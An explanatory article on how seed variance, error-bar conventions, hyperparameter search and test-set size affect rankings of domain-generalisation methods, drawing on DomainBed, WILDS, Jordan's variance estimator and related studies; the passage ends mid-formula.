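# Ranking generalisation methods under distribution shift: mean minus standard deviation, seed variance and the gap to an oracle

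## Comparing generalisation methods on shifted test sets

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and its test data. The training data come from the source distribution, and the test data come from the shifted distribution, called the target. Many training methods aim to produce models that keep working on a target nobody has sampled beforehand. Researchers usually compare these methods by training each one a few times, scoring it on a handful of shifted test sets and ranking the results. Methods near the top often differ by less than one percentage point of accuracy, so the ranking's reliability depends on how much of that difference comes from the methods rather than from chance or from choices made in producing the ranking.

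The Camelyon17 dataset holds 455,954 small image patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to tell whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier in the ordinary way on some of the hospitals. Its accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from those hospitals and 70.3% at a hospital outside the training set. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) still reports a drop for a similar classifier, from 96.6% at the training hospitals to 78.7% and 67.3% at two others. Those two results are eleven points apart, so someone who tested at only one of the two hospitals would judge the model quite differently depending on which they chose.

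Ordinary training here means empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Take n source examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, and a loss ℓ that measures how wrong a prediction is. ERM looks for the model f with the smallest average loss on the pooled source data:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

No term in that sum involves the target. As Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ERM does well when source and target have the same distribution, and it can fail badly when they differ. For instance, a tumour classifier may lower its training loss by relying on the colour of one laboratory's stain, and ERM has no term that discourages this.

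Generalisation methods often add such a term. They record which hospital each example came from and minimise the average loss plus λ times a penalty, where the experimenter sets the weight λ. CORAL (correlation alignment) penalises differences between hospitals in the means and covariances of the network's internal features. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) also penalises differences in these features between hospitals, but uses another measure of distance. Other methods use no penalty. Group DRO gives more weight to whichever source has the highest loss, and Mixup trains on blends of examples from different sources. Each method relies on a guess about what will stay the same between source and target. Training uses no target data, so it cannot test the guess.

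### From training runs to a results table

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, released DomainBed, a software testbed that runs many methods under identical conditions. Five of its nine methods scored as follows on three of its seven image datasets, in per cent of target images classified correctly:

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | Average of all seven |
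|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 47.2 ± 0.4 | 67.0 |
| Mixup | 84.3 ± 0.5 | 69.0 ± 0.1 | 48.9 ± 0.8 | 67.1 |
| CORAL | 86.0 ± 0.2 | 68.6 ± 0.4 | 46.4 ± 0.8 | 67.2 |
| MMD | 85.0 ± 0.2 | 67.7 ± 0.1 | 49.3 ± 1.4 | 66.8 |
| Group DRO | 84.1 ± 0.4 | 66.9 ± 0.3 | 47.0 ± 0.3 | 65.5 |

The entry for ERM on PACS, for example, uses a dataset of pictures in four styles: paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. To get a score for sketches, the experimenter trains a model with ERM on the other three styles and tests it on the sketches. The experimenter then repeats this with each of the other styles as the target.

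Researchers choose how many times to repeat the training, and three runs are customary. Each run has its own training seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. In *Share First, Route What Remains* (2026), the seed also determines how the data is split into training and validation sets, so the spread between runs includes variation from the split, which changing only the initial weights would miss.

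Each method then produces many candidate models, because training depends on hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate or λ that the experimenter fixes in advance) and passes through many checkpoints. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) trains each model for 10,000 steps and evaluates it every 100, so each run gives 100 checkpoints even with fixed hyperparameters. Experimenters usually keep the candidate with the best accuracy on held-out source data, but a different selection rule can pick a model with a different score on the target.

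ERM reached 88.1% on paintings, 78.0% on cartoons, 97.8% on photographs and 79.1% on sketches, and the mean of the four is the 85.7 in the table. Weighting the styles equally is a convention. According to Yu and colleagues, most benchmarks average over their targets in a similar way, but those that study under-represented groups look at the worst group instead. By that standard, ERM's entry would be 78.0. The last column is a further average, across datasets as different as rotated digits and wildlife photographs.

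Finally, the best number in each column goes in bold, which would mean CORAL for PACS, Mixup for Office-Home, MMD for TerraIncognita and CORAL again for the overall average, where it leads ERM by 0.2 points. The bolding depends only on the means, so the same entries would be bold if every ± were ten times as large. The overall average, which decides the ranking, has no ±. Other tables lack some ± values for a different reason. *Share First, Route What Remains* takes some baseline results from earlier papers and has no ± where those papers gave none.

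### What the ± stands for

Two quantities commonly follow the ± sign. The standard deviation describes the spread of single runs around their mean. For n scores xᵢ with mean m, it is

s = √( Σ (xᵢ − m)² / (n − 1) )

The standard error measures the uncertainty of the mean and equals s/√n, where s is the standard deviation over n runs. It shrinks with more runs, while the standard deviation stays roughly the same.

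Suppose a method scores 68, 71 and 77 per cent in three runs. The mean is 72, the deviations are −4, −1 and +5, and their squares add up to 42. The standard deviation is √(42/2) = 4.6, and dividing it by √3 gives a standard error of 2.6. An author could truthfully print "72.0 ± 4.6" or "72.0 ± 2.6", but the second makes the method look much steadier.

The standard deviation also depends on the software. Some programs divide the sum of squares by n instead of n − 1, which for three runs multiplies the standard deviation by √(2/3), or 0.82. The Python library NumPy does this by default, while Matlab divides by n − 1, as the University of Edinburgh course notes *Error bars* point out. With the divisor n, the example gives a standard deviation of 3.7 and a standard error of 2.2, so the same three scores have now produced four different figures.

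Someone who will train and deploy a single model needs the standard deviation, because it indicates how far that model's score may be from the average. Judging whether one method beats another on average requires the standard error. With many runs, the true mean lies within one standard error of the measured mean about two-thirds of the time, but with three runs and normally distributed scores, this falls to 58%.

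Mistaking standard deviations for standard errors would change the comparison of ERM and CORAL on the hospital data. At the unseen hospital, Koh and colleagues report 70.3 (6.4) for ERM and 59.5 (7.7) for CORAL. They state that the parentheses hold standard deviations, and they trained each method ten times on this dataset, so the standard errors are 2.0 and 2.4. For independent runs, the standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Here it is 3.2, and ERM's lead of 10.8 points is more than three times that. A reader who took 6.4 and 7.7 for standard errors would get 10.0 instead and conclude that the two methods were hardly distinguishable. DomainBed prints standard errors in the same position, so readers can't judge the size of a gap against its error unless the table is labelled.

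*DGSAM* (2025) reports two kinds of standard deviation in one table, one across repeated trials and one across test domains, and puts standard errors in a supplement. The spread across domains measures something different from the spread across trials. For ERM on PACS, the four scores above have a standard deviation of 9.2, while the printed ± is 0.5. The NeurIPS conference asks authors to state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and which sources of variation it captures, in a checklist that *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) reproduces. Papers are less careful in practice. *DSP-Reg* (2026) repeats its experiments over three seeds "to ensure statistical significance", but repetition only supplies the numbers for a significance test.

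### DomainBed and the protocols after it

When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz began their comparison, papers on generalisation methods used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing hyperparameters, and some did not say how they had chosen them. A method could outperform its rivals because its inventors had tuned it more thoroughly. Their benchmark, DomainBed, gave every method the same amount of tuning. For each method and test domain, it drew 20 random hyperparameter settings, trained a network with each, and used a fixed rule to select the best one.

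More unusually, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the entire study three times, drawing new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits each time. Many earlier papers with error bars had chosen their hyperparameters once and then varied the seed. Their error bars did not reflect luck in the random search, which may have found a good setting for one method and missed it for another. Every score in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tables is a mean over the three repetitions with its standard error. The first release required training 45,900 networks.

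Under these conditions, ERM performed about as well as the specialised algorithms. Its average was 67.0, 0.2 points below the best of the eight others. If the errors on the seven datasets are independent, the printed figures imply a standard error of about 0.2 for that difference, which is as large as the difference itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) extended the comparison to fourteen algorithms and 58,000 models in the conference version and found much the same result. No algorithm improved on ERM's average by more than one point, and no improvement was significant in a t-test at the 5% level. By contrast, using a larger network improved ERM by 3.7 points.

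That result has limits, some of which are stated in the paper, so it is safer to conclude that no gain was shown than that none exists. The result holds for the datasets, networks and search ranges tested. The random search may also set λ close to zero, which makes many of the rival methods behave like ERM and pulls the scores together. Three repetitions give a t-test little power, so it could easily have missed a real advantage of half a point.

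The two releases also give reason for caution about the error bars. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations, MMD ranked first of nine in 2020 with 49.3 ± 1.4 and last of fourteen in 2021 with 42.2 ± 1.6. The fall of 7.1 points is more than three standard errors. An error estimated from three repetitions is rough, and the software may have changed between the releases, but a reader who had chosen MMD for this task from the first table could not have anticipated the later result.

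Later work still typically holds out one domain at a time and chooses models on source data, but it often tries fewer settings or repeats experiments fewer times, largely to reduce computation. *SWAD* (2021) reported that DomainBed requires 4,142 trained models for each new algorithm, called that too heavy a burden, and narrowed the search to 396. ERM's average rose from 63.3 to 64.2 under the smaller search, so the baseline did not suffer, but this leaves open how much the chosen settings would vary if the search were repeated. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) uses the same reduced search, and *Moment Alignment* (2025) tries five settings instead of DomainBed's 20, for lack of time and computing resources. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) keeps the 20 but repeats the experiment only twice. Some papers still run the full search. *Abduction-Deduction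 Entanglement* (2026), for example, runs 20 settings with three seeds each, which comes to 240 runs for a dataset with four domains.

Some authors deliberately depart from DomainBed's protocol. Those behind the smartphone benchmark choose one configuration by its mean source accuracy over three seeds and report the target scores of those three runs, arguing that this is closer to what a practitioner would deploy. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise retrain only the winning setting in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* The argument is fair, but the spread between such runs measures only how much one tuned model varies, while DomainBed's standard error also includes variation from the hyperparameter search. Among benchmarks outside the DomainBed line, SubpopBench, which covers under-represented groups, kept the automatic random search, according to Yu and colleagues,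 while the language benchmarks GLUE-X and BOSS do not examine model selection.

DomainBed has also been criticised as too lenient. It lets a method use different hyperparameters for each test domain, although a deployed model would face many domains with one setting. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that researchers may have used knowledge of the target when they set the search ranges. Any such knowledge brings a comparison closer to an oracle, a term with two meanings in this field. A trained oracle is a model trained on labelled target data that the compared methods may not use, and its score serves as a ceiling for theirs. Oracle selection means training only on source data but choosing the hyperparameters by accuracy on target data, which raised ERM's average by about two points in DomainBed's first release.

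## How much scores change with the training seed

Choosing models by their target accuracy helps because models that perform equally well on source data can differ on the target. These differences remain even when only the training seed changes. In some experiments, two seeds differ in target accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point, while in others one run generalises almost perfectly and another fails.

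### Why runs that agree on the source can disagree on the target

The effect appears even in a model with two weights, which predicts a number y from two measurements, x₁ and x₂, as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose both measurements always equal y in the source data. Any two weights that add up to 1 then predict perfectly, including (1, 0), which ignores the second measurement, and (0, 1), which ignores the first. Because the measurements are identical, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. A run that starts from the random weights (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and one that starts from (−0.2, 0.1) ends at (0.35, 0.65), both with a source loss of zero.

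On a target where x₁ still equals y but x₂ equals −y, the first run predicts 0.7y − 0.3y = 0.4y, and the second predicts 0.35y − 0.65y = −0.3y, which has the wrong sign. No amount of source data of this kind could have revealed the difference. The runs differ on the target because their seeds gave them different initial weights.

In the hospital data, cell shape and stain colour could correspond to x₁ and x₂. That would fit how much ERM's accuracy varied at the unseen hospital, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points across runs.

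This problem is usually called underspecification, a term that Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google popularised in 2020. It means that the source data and the training procedure allow several equally good solutions, which can be told apart only on new data. Tom McCoy and colleagues gave an early example when they repeatedly fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs scored almost alike on ordinary test sentences but very differently on HANS, a test set with many pairs of sentences that share their words even though one does not follow from the other.

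### Separating real differences from test-set noise

Two models can get different scores on a test set even if they would be equally accurate on unlimited data from the same distribution, simply because they get different items right. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, derived an estimator that removes this part of the spread. It requires a record of which test items each run got wrong, and it has four steps:

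1. Train many models that differ only in the seed, and compute the variance V of their error rates on a test set of n items.
2. For each item i, find εᵢ, the share of runs that get it wrong. Across runs, the error on that item has variance εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).
3. Add up these variances and divide by n². This is the variance the error rate would have if errors on different items were independent.
4. Subtract the result from V and multiply by n/(n − 1).

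Written out, the estimated variance of the true error rate is

σ̂² = n/(n − 1) · ( V − (1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) )

The square root of σ̂² estimates how much accuracy would vary from seed to seed if the test set were unlimited. The estimator works because a model that is really worse makes extra errors on many items, so errors on different items are positively correlated. σ̂² equals the covariance between the errors on two different items, averaged over all pairs.

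Suppose a test set has 100 items. Every run gets the same 60 right, and each of the other 40 is right in half the runs. Step 3 gives 40 × 0.25 / 100² = 0.001, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.2 points. If the runs get those 40 items right or wrong independently, their scores will vary by about that much, and the estimator will return roughly zero. But if half the runs get all 40 right and the other half get none, the scores are 100 and 60, V is 0.04, and the estimated standard deviation is 19.8 points. The shares εᵢ are the same in both cases, so the estimates differ only because the errors occur together in the second.

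Jordan first applied the estimator without distribution shift, to 60,000 runs of the same training procedure on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, but independent errors alone would give 0.145. The true standard deviation was only 0.033 points. As a simpler check, Jordan split the test set in half and picked the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, these runs beat the average by just 0.02 points, so rerunning the training to find a lucky seed would have been almost useless.

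Jordan also gives a way to predict the noise without repeating the training. For two classes, the variance between runs on a test set of n items is about e/(2n), where e is the average error rate, as long as the true differences between runs are negligible and the runs are calibrated as a group. This means, for example, that about 30% of the images that 30% of runs label as cats are cats. With an error rate of 10% and 1,000 items, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.7 points between equally good models. The formula closely fitted 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, but those tasks had no shift, and a group of runs that is calibrated on the source may not be calibrated on the target.

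Training must also have settled for the true differences between seeds to be small. When Jordan trained for 4 passes through the data instead of 64, still with no shift between training and test data, the true standard deviation rose to 0.52 points.

### A thousand identical trainings on ImageNet

To study the effect of shift, Jordan trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The copies had identical hyperparameters. Jordan tested each on five sets of images and used the estimator to remove the noise:

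| Test set | Images | True standard deviation between runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | New photographs from the source | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Photographs collected later to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in unusual positions | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 0.257 |

On the validation set, the measured scores had a standard deviation of 0.118 points, so true differences between runs account for only about 8% of their variance. On each of the three clearly shifted sets, the true variance is at least six times that on ImageNet-V2, and on ImageNet-Sketch it is 57 times that on the validation set. If accuracy is roughly normally distributed, 50 runs will usually include two whose true accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch differs by more than one point.

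With a standard deviation of 0.257 points and three runs for each of two methods, the standard error of the difference is 0.257 × √(2/3) = 0.21 points. A lead of one point would therefore stand out, but one of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance. Most comparisons of generalisation methods use much smaller datasets than ImageNet, and their scores vary more. ERM's ± of 0.4 on the wildlife photographs in DomainBed corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.7 points, although that figure reflects more than the training seed.

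Validation accuracy on the source data explained less than 1% of the variance in accuracy on any of the other sets, so it did not help identify the runs that did well on the target. Noise in the validation scores weakens this relationship, so the true one may be somewhat stronger, but experimenters have only the noisy scores. No seeds were consistently better across the shifted sets either. Runs that did well on sketches did no better than others on ObjectNet. Only the accuracies on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were noticeably related, sharing 14% of their variance, probably because ImageNet-R also contains many sketch-like images.

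Jordan calls the reason for the extra variance unknown, but a revised version of the paper cites a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. They studied a simple classifier and found that runs differ more when the target contains kinds of input that the source lacks, because the initial weights then have more influence. The two-measurement model above behaves the same way, since its runs disagree only on inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ, and the source has none. Jordan's results agree with the theory, because ImageNet-V2 resembles the source and ImageNet-Sketch does not, but five test sets provide only weak evidence.

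### Larger spreads in probes of language models

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern, with larger differences between seeds, in probes, which are small networks that use a language model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is correct. The language model, Llama-3.1-8B, stays fixed, so the seed affects only the probe. The score is 1 if the probe orders answers perfectly by reliability, 0 if it does no better than chance, and negative if it does worse. The table shows means and standard deviations over five seeds, and the training data become less like the test data from left to right. SciQ is a set of science questions.

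| Probe | Trained on the test dataset's own training data | Trained on a mix of other datasets | Trained only on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, tested on SciQ | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.10 |
| Top layer, tested on SciQ | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.12 | −0.02 ± 0.18 |
| Middle layer, average of three test datasets | 0.58 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |

In every row, the spread across seeds grows as the mean falls. On familiar data, the probes for the middle and top layers look almost equally stable, so a researcher who checked the seeds only on that data would not expect a problem.

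Stacey and colleagues describe the variance as low, note that averaging over datasets reduces it, and use a single seed for their main results. Their broad conclusion holds, because the middle-layer probe's average falls from 0.58 to 0.22, a drop about seven times the largest standard deviation in that row. Comparisons between closer scores are less reliable. For the top-layer probe, they compare a single run with the five-seed average. On SciQ, after training on other tasks, the single run scored −0.33, which suggests the probe is systematically wrong, but the five-seed average is about chance.

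Averaging scores lowers their spread even if the probes are no steadier. If three scores each vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.10, their average has a standard deviation of 0.10/√3 ≈ 0.06, close to the 0.05 in the table. The score on any one kind of question still has the larger standard deviation. Five seeds give only a rough estimate of that value. If the scores are normally distributed, a measured standard deviation of 0.10 is compatible with true values from about 0.06 to 0.29.

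### Training seeds and evaluation seeds

Language models add a second source of randomness, because they usually pick each word at random from a set of likely ones. The same model can therefore give different answers when a test is repeated. An evaluation seed fixes the random choices made in one round of testing, just as a training seed fixes those made in one training run.

Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (*Projected Distillation*, 2026) measured how much scores vary between training runs and between evaluation seeds. Their method has a stronger model correct a language model's failed attempts at hard problems, with as few changes as possible, then trains the language model on the corrections. Three training runs on mathematics problems scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems. Retesting one finished model with new evaluation seeds typically changed its scores on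 their larger tests by only about 0.006.

The standard deviation of the three training runs is 0.24. If σ_T is the standard deviation between training runs and σ_E the standard deviation between repeated tests of one model, then with R training runs and E tests of each, the standard error of the method's mean score is

√( σ_T²/R + σ_E²/(R·E) )

Repeating the test shrinks only the second term, so with one training run the standard error stays at 0.24 however many times the experimenter repeats it. With three training runs, each tested once, the standard error falls to 0.14.

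One of the paper's tables gives the first run's score as 0.749 ± 0.003, where the ± is a standard error over evaluation seeds, next to 0.709 for the model before training. This is good evidence that this model improved. But the other two runs ended 0.02 and 0.40 below the untrained model, and the mean of all three is 0.583, so the table does not show that the method improves MATH-500 scores on average. Deshmukh and colleagues themselves say that claims about a method have to be judged against the spread between training seeds.

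The ± can mislead even more when a model always picks the most likely word. Repeated tests then give the same score, apart from small numerical effects in the software, so the standard deviation is zero or close to it even if another training run would score differently.

The models trained on problems similar to those in MATH-500, so distribution shift does not explain the large spread in scores there. Unstable training may be the cause. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, with no shift, and estimated a true standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Seed variance on a target can therefore combine ordinary instability with the effect of the shift, and scores on the target alone cannot separate the two. Running the same estimate on held-out source data would show how much of the spread occurs without the shift.

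### Seeds that split into two groups

Two of the three MATH-500 scores are close together and the third is much lower. Three runs are too few to establish a pattern, but in other experiments the results from different seeds have fallen into separate groups rather than scattering around a mean.

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained networks to say whether two objects in an image are identical. They used four kinds of object: squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of real things. A network trained on one kind could then be tested under distribution shift on the other three. The best network was CLIP ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. After training on squiggles, its median accuracy over five seeds was 99.6% on new squiggles and at least 96.7% on each of the other kinds.

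The medians do not show that one of the five seeds did much worse than the rest on all three shifted sets, while the other four generalised almost perfectly. A second network, CLIP ResNet-50 trained on handwritten characters, had a similar split. Three seeds mostly scored above 80% on the shifted sets, and two scored substantially lower on all of them. Some other combinations of network and training data showed a gap on one or two sets, but none did on all three. In these two cases, unlike in Jordan's ImageNet experiment, a seed that did badly on one shifted set also did badly on the others, as one would expect if the weak runs had never learned the general rule.

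All five runs of each network started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training images. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that this order determines whether a network finds the general solution. Jordan, however, found that multiplying a single initial weight by 1.001 on CIFAR-10 produced a network that disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. If training on the same-different task is as sensitive, any tiny change might affect whether a run finds the general solution, and the order that failed may not be special.

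A mean and a standard deviation are a poor summary when runs fall into two groups with very different scores. If four runs score 97% and a fifth scores 60%, the mean is 89.6%, which isn't close to any run's score, and the standard deviation is 16.5 points, so one standard deviation above the mean is more than 100%. The median, 97%, describes the typical run but doesn't show the risk of a much lower score. Plotting every run's score, as Tartaglini and colleagues do in an appendix, avoids both problems.

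Three runs may also include none of the seeds that fail. If one seed in five fails, the chance that all three runs succeed is 0.8³, or 51%, so about half of three-seed experiments would show high accuracy and hardly any variance. If two in five fail, the chance that all three succeed is still 22%.

Readers can occasionally tell from the reported figures that some seeds gave very different results from others. Deshmukh and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, to train a model to use software tools. The model's accuracy on held-out problems was 0.140 ± 0.140 (mean and standard error over three training seeds). Three non-negative scores have equal mean and standard error only if two of them are zero. Up to rounding, the runs must therefore have scored 0, 0 and 0.42, compared with 0.84 before training. Two runs had lost the ability completely, which the average of 0.14 does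 not show.

### Why tabular data may be steadier

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023), however, found minimal variation between runs with different seeds. The study compared 19 methods on 15 tasks with data in rows and columns, such as predicting who receives food stamps in a region outside the training data. Gardner and colleagues repeated part of it with new seeds, running five models three times on each of three datasets, with a new hyperparameter search for each run, as in DomainBed. The 95% confidence intervals of repeated runs overlapped in all but four cases, which all involved the shifted test set.

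The strength of this evidence depends on the width of the intervals, which reflect the number of test items. The shifted set for food stamps has 48,878 people, and two runs with overlapping intervals there can differ by up to about 0.7 points. Seeds that varied as much as Jordan's did on ImageNet-Sketch would have overlapping intervals more than nine times in ten. The TableShift result therefore does not contradict Jordan's, but it does show that these 45 runs had no collapses like those on the same-different task or MATH-500.

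One possible explanation for the difference is that some simple models have only one best solution for a given training set. Jordan found that a regularised linear model varied by less than 0.01 points between runs, because every run arrives at the same weights. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the models in the check included neural networks, and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, accounted for two of the four exceptions.

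The amount of training data may also affect how much scores vary. The food-stamp task has about 629,000 training examples, compared with 6,400 images in the same-different study and 1,800 examples for each probe. More data can rule out more of the solutions that happen to fit the source. But the hospital dataset is also large, and its scores still vary widely. More patches from the same few hospitals reveal little about which features will work at other hospitals.

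The kind of shift is another possible explanation. Records from a new region have the same columns and mostly familiar values, so this shift is closer to ImageNet-V2 than to sketches. TableShift's hypertension task, by contrast, tests people from body-weight categories absent from the training data, and at least two of the four exceptions occurred there. That fits the theory of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, but the task also has more than 500,000 test items, which makes its intervals very narrow and small differences easiest to detect there.

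Accuracy can also look steady because the models have learned very little. On TableShift's task of predicting high lead levels in children's blood, all 12 methods scored 92.0% on the shifted set in the main study. In that set, 92.0% of the children did not have high levels, so a model that always answers "no" would get the same score with any seed.

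## What a small test set adds to the uncertainty

More training seeds cannot correct for a test set that happens to be easy. Every run faces the same items, so easy items raise all the scores together, and the runs can agree closely on a mean that is several points too high. The ± across seeds does not include this error. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points on each of five tasks across three runs of one model. Its developers expected a small spread because the model always picked the most likely word. They warn against using that spread to judge whether two models differ, because the choice of test items is the main source of uncertainty in benchmark scores.

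### The error of a single score

Suppose that a model would get a share p of all possible target items right, and that the n test items are an independent random sample of them. The result on one item is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The score is the average of n such results, so its standard error, called the binomial standard error, is

√( p(1 − p)/n )

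At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error from sampling test items is 3.2 points for 200 items and 0.46 points for 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many items.

Suppose ten seeds of a method each get 140 or 141 of the same 200 items right, scoring 70.0% or 70.5%. The standard error across the seeds is less than 0.1 points, but the mean is still uncertain by about 3 points as an estimate of accuracy on the target. Averaging the seeds hardly reduces this error, because the runs almost certainly get nearly the same items right. If each run answered just 40 of the items by tossing a coin, the scores would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and ten of them would hardly ever fall within half a point of one another. Jordan's estimator does not remove this error either, since it corrects the spread between runs and not their mean.

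The error matters only if the test items represent a larger target, as they usually do in research on distribution shift, where the target might be future patients at a new hospital. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the error is irrelevant when the items themselves are the goal, as in a driving test with a published list of questions.

### Which errors shrink with more seeds

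Let yₛᵢ be the result of training run s on item i. It has four parts:

yₛᵢ = μ + bᵢ + aₛ + rₛᵢ

Here μ is the method's quality, meaning its average accuracy over all seeds and all target items. The item effect bᵢ is positive if the item is easier than average for this method, and the seed effect aₛ is positive if the run is better than average on the whole target. The remainder rₛᵢ covers everything else, such as a weak run that happens to get a hard item right. If σ_b², σ_a² and σ_r² are the variances of these three effects, the mean score over R runs and n items has the standard error

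√( σ_b²/n + σ_a²/R + σ_r²/(nR) )

Running more seeds shrinks the second and third terms, but the first shrinks only with more test items. A ± across seeds reflects only the second and third terms.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, estimated these variances for small networks that steer an agent through a grid world. The agent sees only part of the map and has to pick up a red ball within 32 steps, and each test map counts as an item. For a network without memory, the variance was 0.091 for maps, 0.003 for seeds and 0.150 for the remainder, which includes randomness in the agent's moves. With these values, the formula gives the following standard errors in percentage points:

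| Source of error | 3 seeds, 64 maps | 30 seeds, 64 maps | 30 seeds, 640 maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps | 3.8 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Seeds | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Remainder | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Total | 5.7 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

The experiment used 30 seeds and 64 maps. The 30 scores had a standard deviation of 8.2 points, so the standard error across seeds was 1.5 points, less than half the total standard error of 4.0. With 64 maps, the map term alone gives a 95% interval of ±7.4 points for new maps. Narrowing that to ±5 would take at least 140 maps, however many seeds were used.

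The breakdown can include other sources of variance. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found that hyperparameter choice, data sampling and initial weights all markedly affect results.

### Comparing two methods on the same items

An easy test set usually raises the scores of both methods, so much of the item effect cancels in the difference between them. Suppose that method A alone is right on u of the n items and method B alone on v. Subtracting B's result from A's gives +1 on u items, −1 on v items and 0 on the rest. The mean of these values is the difference in accuracy, d = (u − v)/n. The mean of their squares is (u + v)/n, so their variance is (u + v)/n − d², and the paired standard error of d is

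√( ( (u + v)/n − d² ) / n )

Suppose ERM gets 140 of 200 test items right and a new method gets 150, a lead of 5 points. The binomial standard errors of the two scores are 3.2 and 3.1 points. If the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points, so the lead looks unremarkable. But suppose both methods are right on the same 138 items, the new method alone is right on 12, and ERM alone is right on 2. They then disagree on only 14 items, so the paired standard error of the difference is 1.8 points, and the lead is 2.7 times that standard error.

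With so few disagreements, counting them directly is a useful check. If the two models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time.

The same accuracies can come with a much larger standard error. If the new method alone were right on 40 items and ERM alone on 30, the lead would still be 5 points, but its standard error would be 4.2 points. Readers therefore cannot work out the paired standard error from a table of accuracies like DomainBed's. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide to testing language models, Miller (2024) encourages researchers to publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores.

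Miller also explains how to plan a test set. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level, a comparison needs about

n = 7.85 · w/δ²

independent items, where w is the variance of the difference on a single item. Miller's example has w = 1/9, so detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. But the example scores each question by the model's exact probability of answering correctly. If each model gives one random answer instead, Miller's figures for that randomness raise w to 4/9 and the requirement to about 3,900 questions. The two methods that disagreed on 14 of 200 items have a w of about 0.07 and would need about 600.

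Pairing cancels only part of the item effect, because some items suit one method better than the other. In the grid world, Reveron-Fonseca compared the network without memory to one with memory. Estimating the gap between them to within 5 points takes 21 seeds for the 64 test maps, but 178 for new maps.

A paired test on one run of each method also does not measure how much the results would vary with other seeds. Wang compared language models that differed only in their training seed, and on one test set, more pairs differed significantly than the random choice of items would explain. A researcher who compared two methods using one run of each could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better method.

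In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) proposed a procedure that allows for error from both the seeds and the test items. It draws a random sample of each with replacement and recalculates the difference between the methods. The p-value is the share of 1,000 repetitions in which the difference has the wrong sign. They compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 seeds each and 60 occupations as test items. When they resampled only the seeds, the p-value was 0.005, so the improvement would have looked clearly significant, but it was 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations and 0.132 when they resampled both.

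### What repeated running can buy

Because a language model's answers vary, researchers often run a test several times and average the scores. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much precision this adds. They gave 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode to 16 models, with five runs for each of two prompts. Since the models stay fixed, there is no training-seed term. If pᵢ is a model's chance of solving problem i, the variance of its score over n problems and R runs of each is

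( σ_b² + μ_w/R ) / n

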